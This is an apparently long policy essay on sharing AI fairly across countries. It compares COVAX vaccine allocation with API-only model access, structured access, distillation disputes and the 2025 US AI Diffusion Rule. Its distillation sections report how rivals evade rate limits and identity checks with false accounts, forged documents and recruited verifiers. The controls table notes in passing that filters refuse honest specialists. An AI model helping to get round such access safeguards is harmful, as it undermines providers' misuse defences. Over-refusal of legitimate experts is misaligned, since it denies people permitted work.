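In an annex to the plan, WHO's own ethics working group listed division by population as one of several options that people could call fair. But its first priority was to use the doses in whatever way would do most to end the pandemic, and its second was to protect those most likely to become seriously ill. It also held that citizenship should make no difference. Anyone who accepts these aims has a reason to use the population rule only as far as it serves those aims.

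### Counting harm instead of heads

In *Science*, Emanuel, Persad and 17 colleagues (2020), mostly philosophers and bioethicists, criticized an earlier draft of WHO's rule. They argued that equal concern means responding in the same way to the same need, and that two countries with the same population can have very different needs. They wrote that it would be unethical to distribute HIV drugs by population and ignore how many people have HIV.

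Suppose two countries have 10 million people each. One has the virus under control and expects 100 deaths, while the other expects 10,000. If COVAX has a million doses, the population rule gives each country half a million. Everyone has the same chance of a dose, but people in the second country face a hundred times the risk of dying without one.

Emanuel and colleagues proposed the Fair Priority Model, which would send doses wherever each one prevents the most harm. It has three phases:

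- In phase 1, the measure is years of life saved. A death counts for the number of years that the person would still have had in a country with the lowest death rates seen anywhere. A death at 30 therefore counts the same in Chad as in Japan, even though people in Chad usually die younger.
- Phase 2 adds two economic measures, the reduction in poverty and the loss of national income that a dose would prevent.
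- In phase 3, countries where the virus is spreading fastest come first, until every country has enough vaccine to stop transmission. Emanuel and colleagues expected this to require immunity in 60 to 70 percent of people.

One objection is that the model rewards governments that handled the pandemic badly. Emanuel and colleagues reply that the people at risk often had little say in what their government did, and that doctors still treat smokers for lung cancer. Another objection is that governments might exaggerate their outbreaks to get more vaccine. Emanuel and colleagues think this is unlikely, because a government also has to reassure investors and visitors.

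The model proposed by Emanuel and colleagues would let COVAX hold back doses from a country that cannot give them to people, since they would go to waste. Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues (2021), in *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines*, object that nobody should get lower priority because they live in a country with poor infrastructure. They agree with Emanuel and colleagues that fairness is owed to individuals, and they doubt that equal division between countries would produce the greatest health benefit. But they insist that outsiders must help with delivery. One of the first vaccines needed storage at −70°C, and only 28 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had a reliable energy supply. Emanuel and colleagues also favour such help, so the disagreement is about what to do with the doses in the meantime, when any sent to a place that cannot store them would spoil without helping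 anyone there.

Harris (2020), in *Combatting Covid-19*, rejects the model for a different reason. He holds that each person should count for one, whatever their age, and that years of life should not be counted as if they were people. Counting lives rather than years can change which country comes first. Suppose a batch of vaccine could prevent either 100 deaths in one country, among old people who would each lose 10 years, or 40 deaths in another, among younger people who would each lose 40 years. The first country has priority if we count lives saved (100 to 40), but the second does if we count years saved (1,600 to 1,000).

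Harris would put health workers and people over 65 near the front of the queue. That order is reasonable within one country, but Emanuel and colleagues point out that if COVAX used such groups to divide doses between countries, poor countries would receive less vaccine, even though the same standard applied to every individual. These countries have fewer old people and fewer health workers per head because their people die younger and their health systems are weaker.

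*Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* treats priority for the neediest and equal treatment of equals as formal axioms, and shows that exactly one method of division satisfies both. It is harder to say how much worse a simple rule of dividing doses in proportion to population is in practice. *Optimal spatial evaluation of a pro rata vaccine distribution rule for COVID-19* compared this rule with an optimised split in a model of regions within a single country. The optimised split generally did better, even allowing for uncertainty about the disease and people's behaviour, but the population rule did relatively well when vaccine was plentiful, people moved around and the regions had similar populations. Countries differ from one another more than regions do, which strengthens the case against the population rule, although forecasts for many countries are also harder to make.

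### What happened to the doses

COVAX delivered far less than it had planned in 2021, when the doses mattered most. The figures below for March 2021 come from *The Politics of Covid-19 Vaccine Distribution and Recognition*; those for July from *Rich nations dip into COVAX supply while poor wait for shots*, an Associated Press report on WHYY; those for August from Devex; those for the end of 2021 from 3ie, a research organisation that supported an evaluation of COVAX; and those for 2023 from Gavi.

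| By | Planned doses | Delivered doses |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2021 | 100 million | 38 million |
| July 2021 | 640 million | 210 million |
| End of August 2021 | | 230 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | Close to 1 billion |
| End of 2023 | | Nearly 2 billion |

Africa was to receive 600 million doses in 2021, enough for a fifth of its people. By mid-August, about 51 million had arrived, according to The Outlier's *Covax in Africa* (2021).

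Wealthy nations bought much of the early supply while COVAX was still signing up members and raising money, as the organisations behind COVAX complained in UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022*. By 20 August 2021, high-income countries had confirmed purchases of 6.8 billion doses, compared with 3.3 billion for COVAX and 288 million for low-income countries buying on their own, according to Taylor (2021). Britain's private deals alone amounted to eight doses per resident.

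Countries with vaccine factories also kept doses at home. COVAX's biggest supplier, the Serum Institute of India, stopped sharing vaccine in April 2021 because of a surge of cases in India. In September COVAX cut its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses. BusinessWorld's *COVAX goal held back by India export restrictions* lists India's restrictions among the causes, along with manufacturing problems at two Western companies. Gavi says export bans and other obstacles delayed large deliveries until the third quarter.

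Emanuel and colleagues had proposed that in such cases a government may put its own citizens first only until it has enough vaccine that each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. After that, it should release doses to countries that still cannot control the virus. India had not reached this point in April 2021, so its decision was easier to defend than that of a rich country that kept stockpiling after it had stopped the spread.

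The equal-shares rule also caused a smaller problem, because it took no account of the vaccine a member had bought elsewhere. In June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than twice what it sent to all of Africa that month. Britain was entitled to them. *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines* (Yoo, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) reports that countries paying their own way could buy COVAX doses for between 10 and 50 percent of their people. Britain had also given the programme more than $860 million in a year, and COVAX needed rich members' money and their influence with manufacturers.

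COVAX gave up the rule after nine months. In October 2021, for the first time, it sent doses only to the countries with the lowest coverage, according to Our Today's *In a pandemic first, COVAX will only send COVID shots* (2021). The Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group, the expert panel that checked COVAX's allocations, welcomed the change in *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access* (2021) because the new method counted vaccine from every source. The method still differed from the Fair Priority Model, since it was based on how many people had been vaccinated and ignored how many deaths a dose would prevent.

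By then no method of dividing COVAX's doses could have made much difference to the world as a whole. In December the Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group reported in *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021) that it had approved the allocation of 730 million doses, while people around the world had received about 8 billion. Dividing less than a tenth of the supply fairly leaves the rest as unequal as before. Since neither WHO's rule nor Emanuel and colleagues' could bring in doses that rich states had already bought, the record provides little evidence about which rule was better.

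Yoo and colleagues found that COVAX's subsidies went disproportionately to poorer countries, but deliveries among those countries were still very uneven. By 23 January 2022, Togo had received 0.45 doses per person and Chad 0.08. Giving two doses to a fifth of the population would have taken 0.4 doses per person. Some countries received less because their governments had no plan for distributing the vaccine.

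By the end of 2023, 57 percent of people in the 92 poorer economies that COVAX subsidised had received two doses, compared with 67 percent worldwide. Gavi credits the programme with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in those economies. Gavi is assessing its own programme, but COVAX supplied 74 percent of all the doses that low-income countries received, so a large effect is plausible. The final percentages make the division look fairer than it was, because early doses were more useful than late ones. Six months after the first vaccine was approved, 1 percent of people in low-income countries and 43 percent in high-income countries had been vaccinated, according to *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?*.

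### Dividing 300 units of computing

The same choice would arise if donors paid for computing power and offered it to countries without enough of their own. Suppose they have 300 units to divide among three countries with populations of 5 million, 50 million and 245 million. The figures in brackets are units per million people.

| Rule | Country of 5 million | Country of 50 million | Country of 245 million |
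|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per country | 100 (20) | 100 (2) | 100 (0.41) |
| Equal shares per head | 5 (1) | 50 (1) | 245 (1) |
| Per head, counting each person in the middle country double for need | 4 (0.86) | 86 (1.71) | 210 (0.86) |

For the last row, the middle country counts as if it had 100 million people, which makes 350 million in all. Each million then gets 300/350 of a unit, or about 0.86.

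Equal shares per country give someone in the smallest country 49 times as much as someone in the largest. That is hard to justify if the claim belongs to people. It is easier to justify where the resources needed do not depend on population, since adapting a model to a national language takes about as much computing for 5 million speakers as for 50 million. WHO did something similar by letting small states receive more than their percentage in a single shipment. Donors could also set a minimum for each country. If each got 10 units and the remaining 270 were divided by population, the three countries would receive 14.5, 55 and 230.5 units.

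To divide by need, which looks like the best rule in principle, somebody has to decide that need in the middle country is double and not triple. Epidemiologists could at least estimate deaths, but there is no accepted measure of the combined value of computing to a clinic, a school and a tax office. Governments would also have more reason to exaggerate their need than they had in the pandemic, because reporting a shortage of chips would not keep tourists away, as reporting many infections could. Need is also different from benefit. If the middle country is needy because few of its clinics have an internet connection, an extra unit might do less good there than elsewhere, and a rule modelled on the one proposed by Emanuel and colleagues would send the unit elsewhere until the clinics were connected.

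COVAX's experience with Britain matters here too. If the smallest country is rich and already has 60 units, it still gets 5 more under equal shares per head. Under the method COVAX adopted in October 2021, it would get none, and the other two would get about 51 and 249. Donors who know little about need could sensibly start with equal shares per head, with a minimum for small countries and a deduction for what each country already has.

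### Withholding from everyone what cannot reach everyone

The view that inequality is bad in itself faces a well-known difficulty, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection. If a new model would help doctors in 100 countries but another 90 lacked the connections to use it, the developer could remove this inequality by withholding the model from all 190. No patient would be better off, and many would be worse off. Yet anyone who holds this view has to say that the world would be better in one way. Parfit's objection is that a change can hardly be better in any way if it is better for nobody.

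Some egalitarians, such as Larry Temkin, accept that withholding the model would remove an unfairness, but would still release it because they think equality is only one value among several and the harm to patients matters more. Parfit described another view, on which equality has no value in itself but benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Someone who holds this view has no reason to withhold the model and a strong reason to spend the next grant on connections in the 90 countries before improving the service in the 100. The two positions lead to the same policy in most practical cases.

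The people who designed the vaccine rules took care to avoid levelling down. If one country was not ready for its doses, WHO would let other countries move on to their next batch so that no dose sat unused. Once the late country was ready, it would get faster deliveries until it caught up. Emanuel and colleagues would also let the rest of the world move to the next phase while a few countries struggled.

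Asking rich countries to wait is easier to justify when another country can use what they give up. The Conversation reported that WHO called in August 2021 for a pause on booster shots so that people in poorer countries could get their first doses. A dose that Britain did not use could go to Kenya. An hour on a chip can be reallocated in the same way, but withholding a model's weights from Britain gives Kenya nothing. Withholding them can still benefit someone if the model is dangerous, for example a hospital that criminals would otherwise have used it to attack. The objection that withholding helps nobody doesn't apply in that case, but the reason for withholding is then the danger, and inequality adds no further reason.

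### Where vaccines are a poor guide to AI

COVAX needed a rule for dividing vaccine doses because each dose could be used only once, but model weights don't need one because every country can have a copy. The closest thing to weights in the pandemic was the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, which is of little use without a factory, just as weights are of little use without chips. The shortages of 2021 led Christian Happi, an infectious-disease expert at Redeemer's University in Nigeria, to call for Africa to make more of its own vaccine instead of relying on COVAX. Gavi later set aside up to $1 billion to support vaccine manufacturing in Africa. The corresponding demand in AI is for weights and chips instead of a service from abroad.

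Computing power is more like vaccine doses, because its supply is limited. But someone vaccinated in Nairobi stayed protected whatever India or Britain decided the following week, while a clinic that relies on computing power or a model in another country can lose access overnight.

People could also tell when a country had enough vaccine, so Emanuel and colleagues could set their limit on national preference at the point where the virus stopped spreading. A government can always find another use for computing power, so a similar limit would have to be a political choice, such as a fixed percentage of capacity.

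The largest difference between vaccines and AI models is that nobody can use a vaccine dose to attack other people. COVAX therefore had to worry that a ruling elite might hoard its country's doses, but not that a recipient might use them against everyone else. Vaccinating people abroad also tends to protect the donor, and COVAX's partners stressed this with the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe". Rich states still bought up the supply. With a powerful model, the donor's own safety can be a reason against sharing, because the same weights that help a hospital in one country may help someone break into a hospital's network in another.

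## The proposal to give access only through an API

A developer that fears criminals or a hostile state might misuse its model can still let most of the world use it by keeping the weights on its own computers and selling access through an API. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, chose this arrangement in 2020, after releasing the weights of an earlier model, which it could not undo.

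### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released a second version in May, a third in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

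*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily generated text fools people, a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model, and OpenAI's staff watched online forums for signs of misuse. The staff found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, but no misuse on a large scale. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forums reveal little about states and sophisticated criminals.

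The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists, who wrote alarming headlines, while the public could not examine it. The secrecy could not have lasted much longer anyway, because students at Brown University had already built and published a similar model. OpenAI also could not recall a version once it was released, so if serious misuse had appeared in September, it could only have held back the last of the four versions.

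OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the next and much stronger model. Customers could use it only through an API, and OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling the service would pay for research. The model was so large that few organisations could have run it. And the company could respond to misuse, whereas with an open release "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". At first OpenAI admitted only approved customers, and it reviewed each product before launch, asking how risky the product was and who would use it.

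The first reason is commercial, so OpenAI earned money from its own judgement that publishing was unsafe. The judgement could still be right, but this is a reason to want someone else to check it. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing, according to Fortune (2025). He said this just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, so competition may have influenced him more than any new evidence about safety.

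### Using a tool without holding its design

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the practice and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that does useful work. A developer that shares a model only as information cannot share just enough to allow the good uses. Researchers at Microsoft tried to do this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people then could not use it at all, while others found substitute code online and could use the model however they liked.

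Structured access lets people use a model without giving them the information needed to run it themselves. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying it, since anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its safeguards. By this definition, GPT-3 is an example of structured access but GPT-2 is not, because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could change it.

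The ethical case for API-only access combines this idea with the moral arguments for sharing. None of those arguments requires a developer to hand over weights, as long as people can really use the model. A developer that starts with an API can still publish the weights a year later if the model proves harmless, but it cannot take back weights it has published. So if nobody knows how dangerous a model is, and an API gives users most of what they want, users lose little when the developer starts with an API.

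The case for API-only access is weaker when either condition fails. A model that people have used for two years is less likely to surprise them, so there is less reason to keep delaying publication. A clinic without a dependable internet connection gets little from an API, a problem that Shevlane recognises for self-driving cars. The option of publishing later is also valuable only if the developer might use it, and a company that depends on API sales has a reason not to publish.

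### The controls in 2026

As of late 2026, the leading American developers sell access to their best generally available models through their own apps and APIs and through cloud companies. They no longer approve every customer in advance. Anthropic, for example, offers its Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable models to the public but restricts its Mythos models to selected users. Several Chinese companies also sell API access but publish the weights of many of their models.

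If the health ministry signs up for an American API, it is subject to some or all of these controls:

| Control | How it works | Harm it aims to prevent | Cost to a user abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country list | The provider refuses connections and payment cards from places not on its list | Use by hostile governments and the firms they control | Everyone in an unlisted country loses access, whatever they wanted it for |
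| Identity check | The user shows a government ID and may have to take a live selfie | One organisation posing as thousands of customers | People without the right document fail |
| Use policy | The provider bans some uses and may review others | Spam, harassment, reckless products | A foreign company decides which local uses are too risky |
| Filters | Software checks requests and answers, and blocks some | Help with weapons or break-ins | Honest specialists, such as disease researchers, get refusals |
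| Monitoring | The provider keeps records and searches them for suspicious patterns | Misuse that looks harmless one request at a time | The provider can see confidential work |
| Rate limits | The provider caps the number of requests per account | Mass-produced spam, distillation | A national service may reach the cap on a busy day |
| Correction | The provider changes the model or the rules for everyone | Further harm from a flaw found after launch | A system that the ministry has tested may start to behave differently |
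| Withdrawal | The provider closes an account or a whole model | Further abuse | Work that relies on the model stops |

Some of these drawbacks depend a good deal on where the user is. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that turns away anyone who wants to use its model for medical diagnosis. That rule is sensible where patients can see a doctor instead. But in a clinic with one nurse and no doctor, patients may have to choose between an imperfect diagnosis and none, and the country's health ministry knows more about those conditions than a company in San Francisco does. Providers could let national health authorities approve such uses in their own countries.

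Identity checks are easier to pass in some countries than in others. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a user needs an original photo ID and a device with a camera. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, IDs on a phone and temporary paper IDs, so someone whose government takes months to print a card could be locked out while waiting. A contractor, Persona, holds the images. The payment rules can also block people by mistake. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that someone who has gone online in an unlisted country may still get an error message after returning home.

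Filters examine individual requests and answers, while monitoring can reveal a pattern across many of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters talking to at least 25,000 users. It detected the fraud from the pattern across conversations, since no single one revealed it, and closed the accounts. It could not have done this if the studio had been running the model on its own machines.

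An API lets a provider stop misuse that it has noticed, but monitoring often comes too late to prevent harm. Anthropic also describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and a criminal who used one stolen API key for about three weeks.

### How much an API keeps secret

The case for API-only access also assumes that users cannot copy the model's abilities. Evidence from 2026 suggests that well-funded rivals can copy a good part of them by distillation. In February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 false accounts to collect answers from Claude. In September, it named more companies and gave larger numbers.

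| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

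The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total, though part of the increase may come from better detection.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants its government to act against them, so it has an interest in making this accusation, but others have made it too. OpenAI told American lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and call distillation the core of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry replied that the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

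*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the Americans want to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.) Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique, so the dispute is about permission.

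A defender of the Chinese companies could add that American developers trained their own models on the writing of millions of people without asking them. That is a fair point about learning from other people's text, but it does not excuse using customers' data or stolen API keys. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude, some of which contained names and company secrets.

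Rate limits are a poor defence against distillation. Anthropic told lawmakers in June that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). That is an average of fewer than 26 exchanges per account per day. A nurse could easily ask that many questions in a shift, so a limit low enough to stop the average false account would also stop her.

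Identity checks work better, but Uren describes a trade in getting Chinese customers past them. Some intermediaries forge documents, and others send agents to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass the check in person. Uren thinks government measures short of a complete ban will have little effect because there is too much money in the trade. Chinese customers pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because resellers also sell records of customers' conversations to model makers. A professor in Shanghai, whom Anthropic excludes, may therefore pay far less for Claude than a clinic in a country Anthropic serves.

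An API therefore keeps the weights secret, but rivals can still copy some of the model's abilities without its safeguards. It does delay a rival and add to its expenses. Narrower access seems to protect a model better, since Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is closed to the public. This is a problem for a proposal that promises both wide use and a closely held model, because distillers are harder to detect when a provider serves more people.

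### What it costs

The simplest objection is that many people cannot afford the service. One way to judge affordability is to compare average income per head, in rounded World Bank figures for 2023, with a subscription at $20 a month, for several years the standard American price of both ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro.

| | Malawi | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average income per year | About $600 | About $80,000 |
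| Subscription per year | $240 | $240 |
| Share of average income | 40 percent | 0.3 percent |

The subscription would have to cost about 15 cents a month in Malawi to take the same share of income there as it does in the United States.

With an API, the ministry could pay only for the text its nurses use instead of buying subscriptions. Suppose each nurse gets 20 answers of 500 tokens a day, 250 days a year. Those 2.5 million tokens would cost $2.75 at the early-2025 price of DeepSeek v3, or $55 for a much better model at twenty times that price. Processing the nurses' questions would cost extra. For a poor country, $55 per nurse is a real expense, but it is small enough for a donor to cover.

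Price is the easiest objection to API-only access to address. Regional pricing would help individuals. Anthropic already varies the price of Claude Pro by region, and in 2025 OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. But very low prices attract resellers, who already collect free sign-up credits in bulk and split single subscriptions between several customers. They would also buy up 15-cent accounts in Malawi. A discount for a ministry with a known list of staff is much harder to exploit.

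### Dependence on someone else's permission

A ministry whose clinics rely on an API needs the company's continued consent. Shevlane considers a version of this objection, that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and suggests a shared platform where experts decide who may use which models. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power. In the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, publication gives each user the freedom to use the model as they like, but no power over how others use it. Publication may also help those who are already powerful the most. For example, if everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still be the only people with a legal right to make arrests with them.

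The argument about freedom and power is correct but incomplete. Hohfeld's concept of an immunity, which is protection against someone else's power to change your position, fits the ministry's case better. A ministry that holds a model's weights has an immunity against losing the model, even though it gains no power over other users. Critics of dependence want this immunity, and a better-governed API does not provide it.

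Regulation does not remove the problem for users abroad, because the regulator is likely to be the provider's own government. The ministry then depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign company. An international body would be fairer, but the United States and China would have to give it authority over their companies.

A contract can cover much of what the company might do. It can require a year's notice before the company withdraws a model, keep a tested version available for a fixed period and provide for compensation. But it cannot stop the provider's government from ordering the service closed, as the American government in effect did in June 2026. Local hosting would protect the ministry from a sudden order, unless the model has a lock. Shevlane describes such locks, including weights that work only with a secret key or a licence that expires. They would make a developer more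 willing to let others host its weights, but they would also let the developer switch the model off.

The power to refuse access sometimes protects people. Shevlane points out that a developer could use structured access to refuse governments that want AI for political repression. An API provider can serve a state's health ministry while refusing its secret police, but nobody can do this once the model's weights are open.

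### Who sees the questions

Anthropic's disclosures show how much a foreign company can learn from monitoring. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also says that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets useful to defenders, and that it hopes such insights will inform governments. These users had got around its country ban, and Anthropic had a good reason to search their activity because it was looking for dangerous biology. But a government preparing for trade talks with Washington would have cause to worry about putting its plans into the same system.

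Choosing a Chinese provider does not necessarily solve this. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent Claude some requests from customers who believed they were using a Chinese model. It reports that these requests included surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database.

The usual reply is that governments already trust foreign companies with their email and files. The ministry can also remove patients' names before sending data, and Shevlane thinks that providers can monitor use in ways that protect privacy. A contract could also forbid the provider to keep any requests. But Anthropic says that researchers linked to adversarial states have abused such terms to avoid detection, and it considers some stored data necessary for finding misuse. At some point, then, the ministry's need for confidentiality conflicts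 with the provider's need to monitor use.

Local hosting resolves the conflict in the ministry's favour by removing most of the monitoring. This is worthwhile for a model that summarises patient records, because such a model would be of little use to an attacker, but less so for one that can help design a pathogen.

### Languages, inspection and adaptation

When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, it offered help with "virtually any English language task". Models now work in many languages, but a company that depends on sales will improve them first where customers can pay. With open weights, people can make those improvements themselves. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), some models can apply what they learn in one language to another, so people might adapt an open model to languages that have very little written text.

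An API allows some adaptation. As early as 2020, OpenAI's customers could train the model on their own examples without receiving the weights. The ministry could therefore supply good translations in Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, as training examples, and its contract could require the model to pass a test in Chichewa before the ministry pays anything. But the provider still decides which changes to permit and whether to carry them over to its next model. Local hosting helps only if the licence allows the operator to retrain the model.

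Inspection raises a similar problem. Shevlane proposes that outside researchers send the developer an analysis program, which the developer would run on the model and return the results. Researchers could then study a model without being able to copy it. But somebody has to choose the researchers, and OpenAI's first academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants and admitted very few of them at first. Auditors may also fear that they will lose access if they publish something unflattering. To reduce this risk, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

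The ministry could negotiate a contractual right to test the model, but it would still struggle to tell whether the model answering today is the one it tested last month. For example, over ten days Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests meant for its own model, Kimi, and Anthropic says the users thought Kimi was answering. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines can at least check that the model file has not changed.

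### Countries and companies that providers refuse

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* has 188 entries, including some of the poorest countries in the world, such as Burundi, Malawi and South Sudan, so poverty clearly doesn't keep a country off the list. In May 2026 it left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. Companies sometimes leave out countries for reasons other than hostility. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* reports that Anthropic left out Canada when it opened its chatbot to 95 countries in 2023.

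In September 2025, Anthropic began restricting access by ownership as well as location. According to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, it already refused companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The new rule, in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, excludes any organisation, wherever it operates, that companies from such places control, including any they own more than 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this a first for an American AI company. A clinic chain in Zambia would lose access if it were 60 percent Chinese-owned but would probably keep it at 40 percent, even if its work were the same.

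Anthropic's first reason is that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary may not be able to refuse. It also wanted to stop companies from using subsidiaries to distil its models. The first reason is serious. It concerns what the parent company's government can compel, whatever the nationality of the staff, so a Chinese doctor at a Zambian-owned clinic can still use Claude. The distillation campaigns of 2026 suggest that the second reason was also sound, but they grew after the rule took effect, which suggests that it did not achieve its aim.

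The country lists are harder to defend because they exclude whole populations. A schoolteacher in Havana has the same claim to a decent minimum as one in Lilongwe, and neither has much influence over what their government does. The provider can reply that it has no reliable way to tell the teacher in Havana from an official, and that its own government's sanctions may leave it no choice. Cheaper subscriptions and better contracts would not help her, because the provider will not deal with her at all. Local hosting would not help either if the developer is not allowed to license the model to anyone in her country. A narrower remedy would be to license named hospitals and schools in excluded countries, much as sanctions laws often exempt food and medicine. Without such licenses, her lawful alternative is a model whose weights someone else has published.

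## The American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This "AI Diffusion Rule" sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much computing power most of them could import. When a company chooses not to serve a country, customers there can try another company, but this rule would have bound every seller of advanced AI chips. President Trump's administration abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. The caps were never enforced, so all accounts of their effects are forecasts.

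### An earlier dispute over a supercomputer

In the 1980s India wanted an American supercomputer, mainly to forecast the monsoon. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* recounts that the Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. By 1987 the Reagan administration had been arguing about the sale for years, and the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-range machine, the Cray X-MP/14. Two years later the next administration faced the same question about Brazil and Israel.

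The Pentagon had reason to worry because India had set off a nuclear device in 1974 and would test weapons again in 1998. But India had asked for a more powerful machine than it got, and in 1988 its government founded a centre to build supercomputers at home, which finished its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. American caution had helped create a supplier that the United States did not control. An ordinary phone is now faster than the disputed Cray, so a refusal could at most have delayed India's access to that much computing power.

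### Who could import what

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation's text, lists 18 close allies. Every other country was in the middle tier unless it was under a US arms embargo.

| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No national cap | No licence needed for companies based there, under security conditions |
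| Middle | About 150 countries, including India, Israel, Kenya, Poland and Switzerland | Licences up to a national cap for 2025 to 2027, then refusal | BIS would normally refuse companies based there |
| Bottom | Arms-embargoed countries such as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus Macau | BIS would normally refuse | BIS would normally refuse |

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, converts this into 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing roughly $1.25 billion.

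Countries in the middle tier could get more chips than their cap allowed in three ways. A single buyer could import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap. A government that gave the US suitable assurances could have its cap doubled. A company based in the middle tier could also apply for its own allowance, separate from the country's, which would rise to about 320,000 H100s in a given country by 2027. In return, the company had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, report its stock of chips twice a year and tell BIS who its customers were.

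American cloud companies could get one authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the top tier together, with no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

### What the caps would have allowed

A middle-tier country could have done a lot with these chips. In the table, each copy of Kimi K3 is assumed to need 32 H200 chips, because the model fills the memory of about twenty and the computation needs room too. The H200 counts the same as the H100 under the rule. The last column shows how long the chips would take to train a model using 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for a powerful model, if all of them worked together at 40 percent of their rated speed.

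| Allowance | H100 equivalents | Copies of Kimi K3 | Time to train at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 1,699 | 53 | 4.7 years |
| National cap | 49,901 | About 1,560 | 59 days |
| National cap, doubled | 99,802 | About 3,100 | 29 days |
| One authorised company, 2027 | 319,874 | About 10,000 | 9 days |

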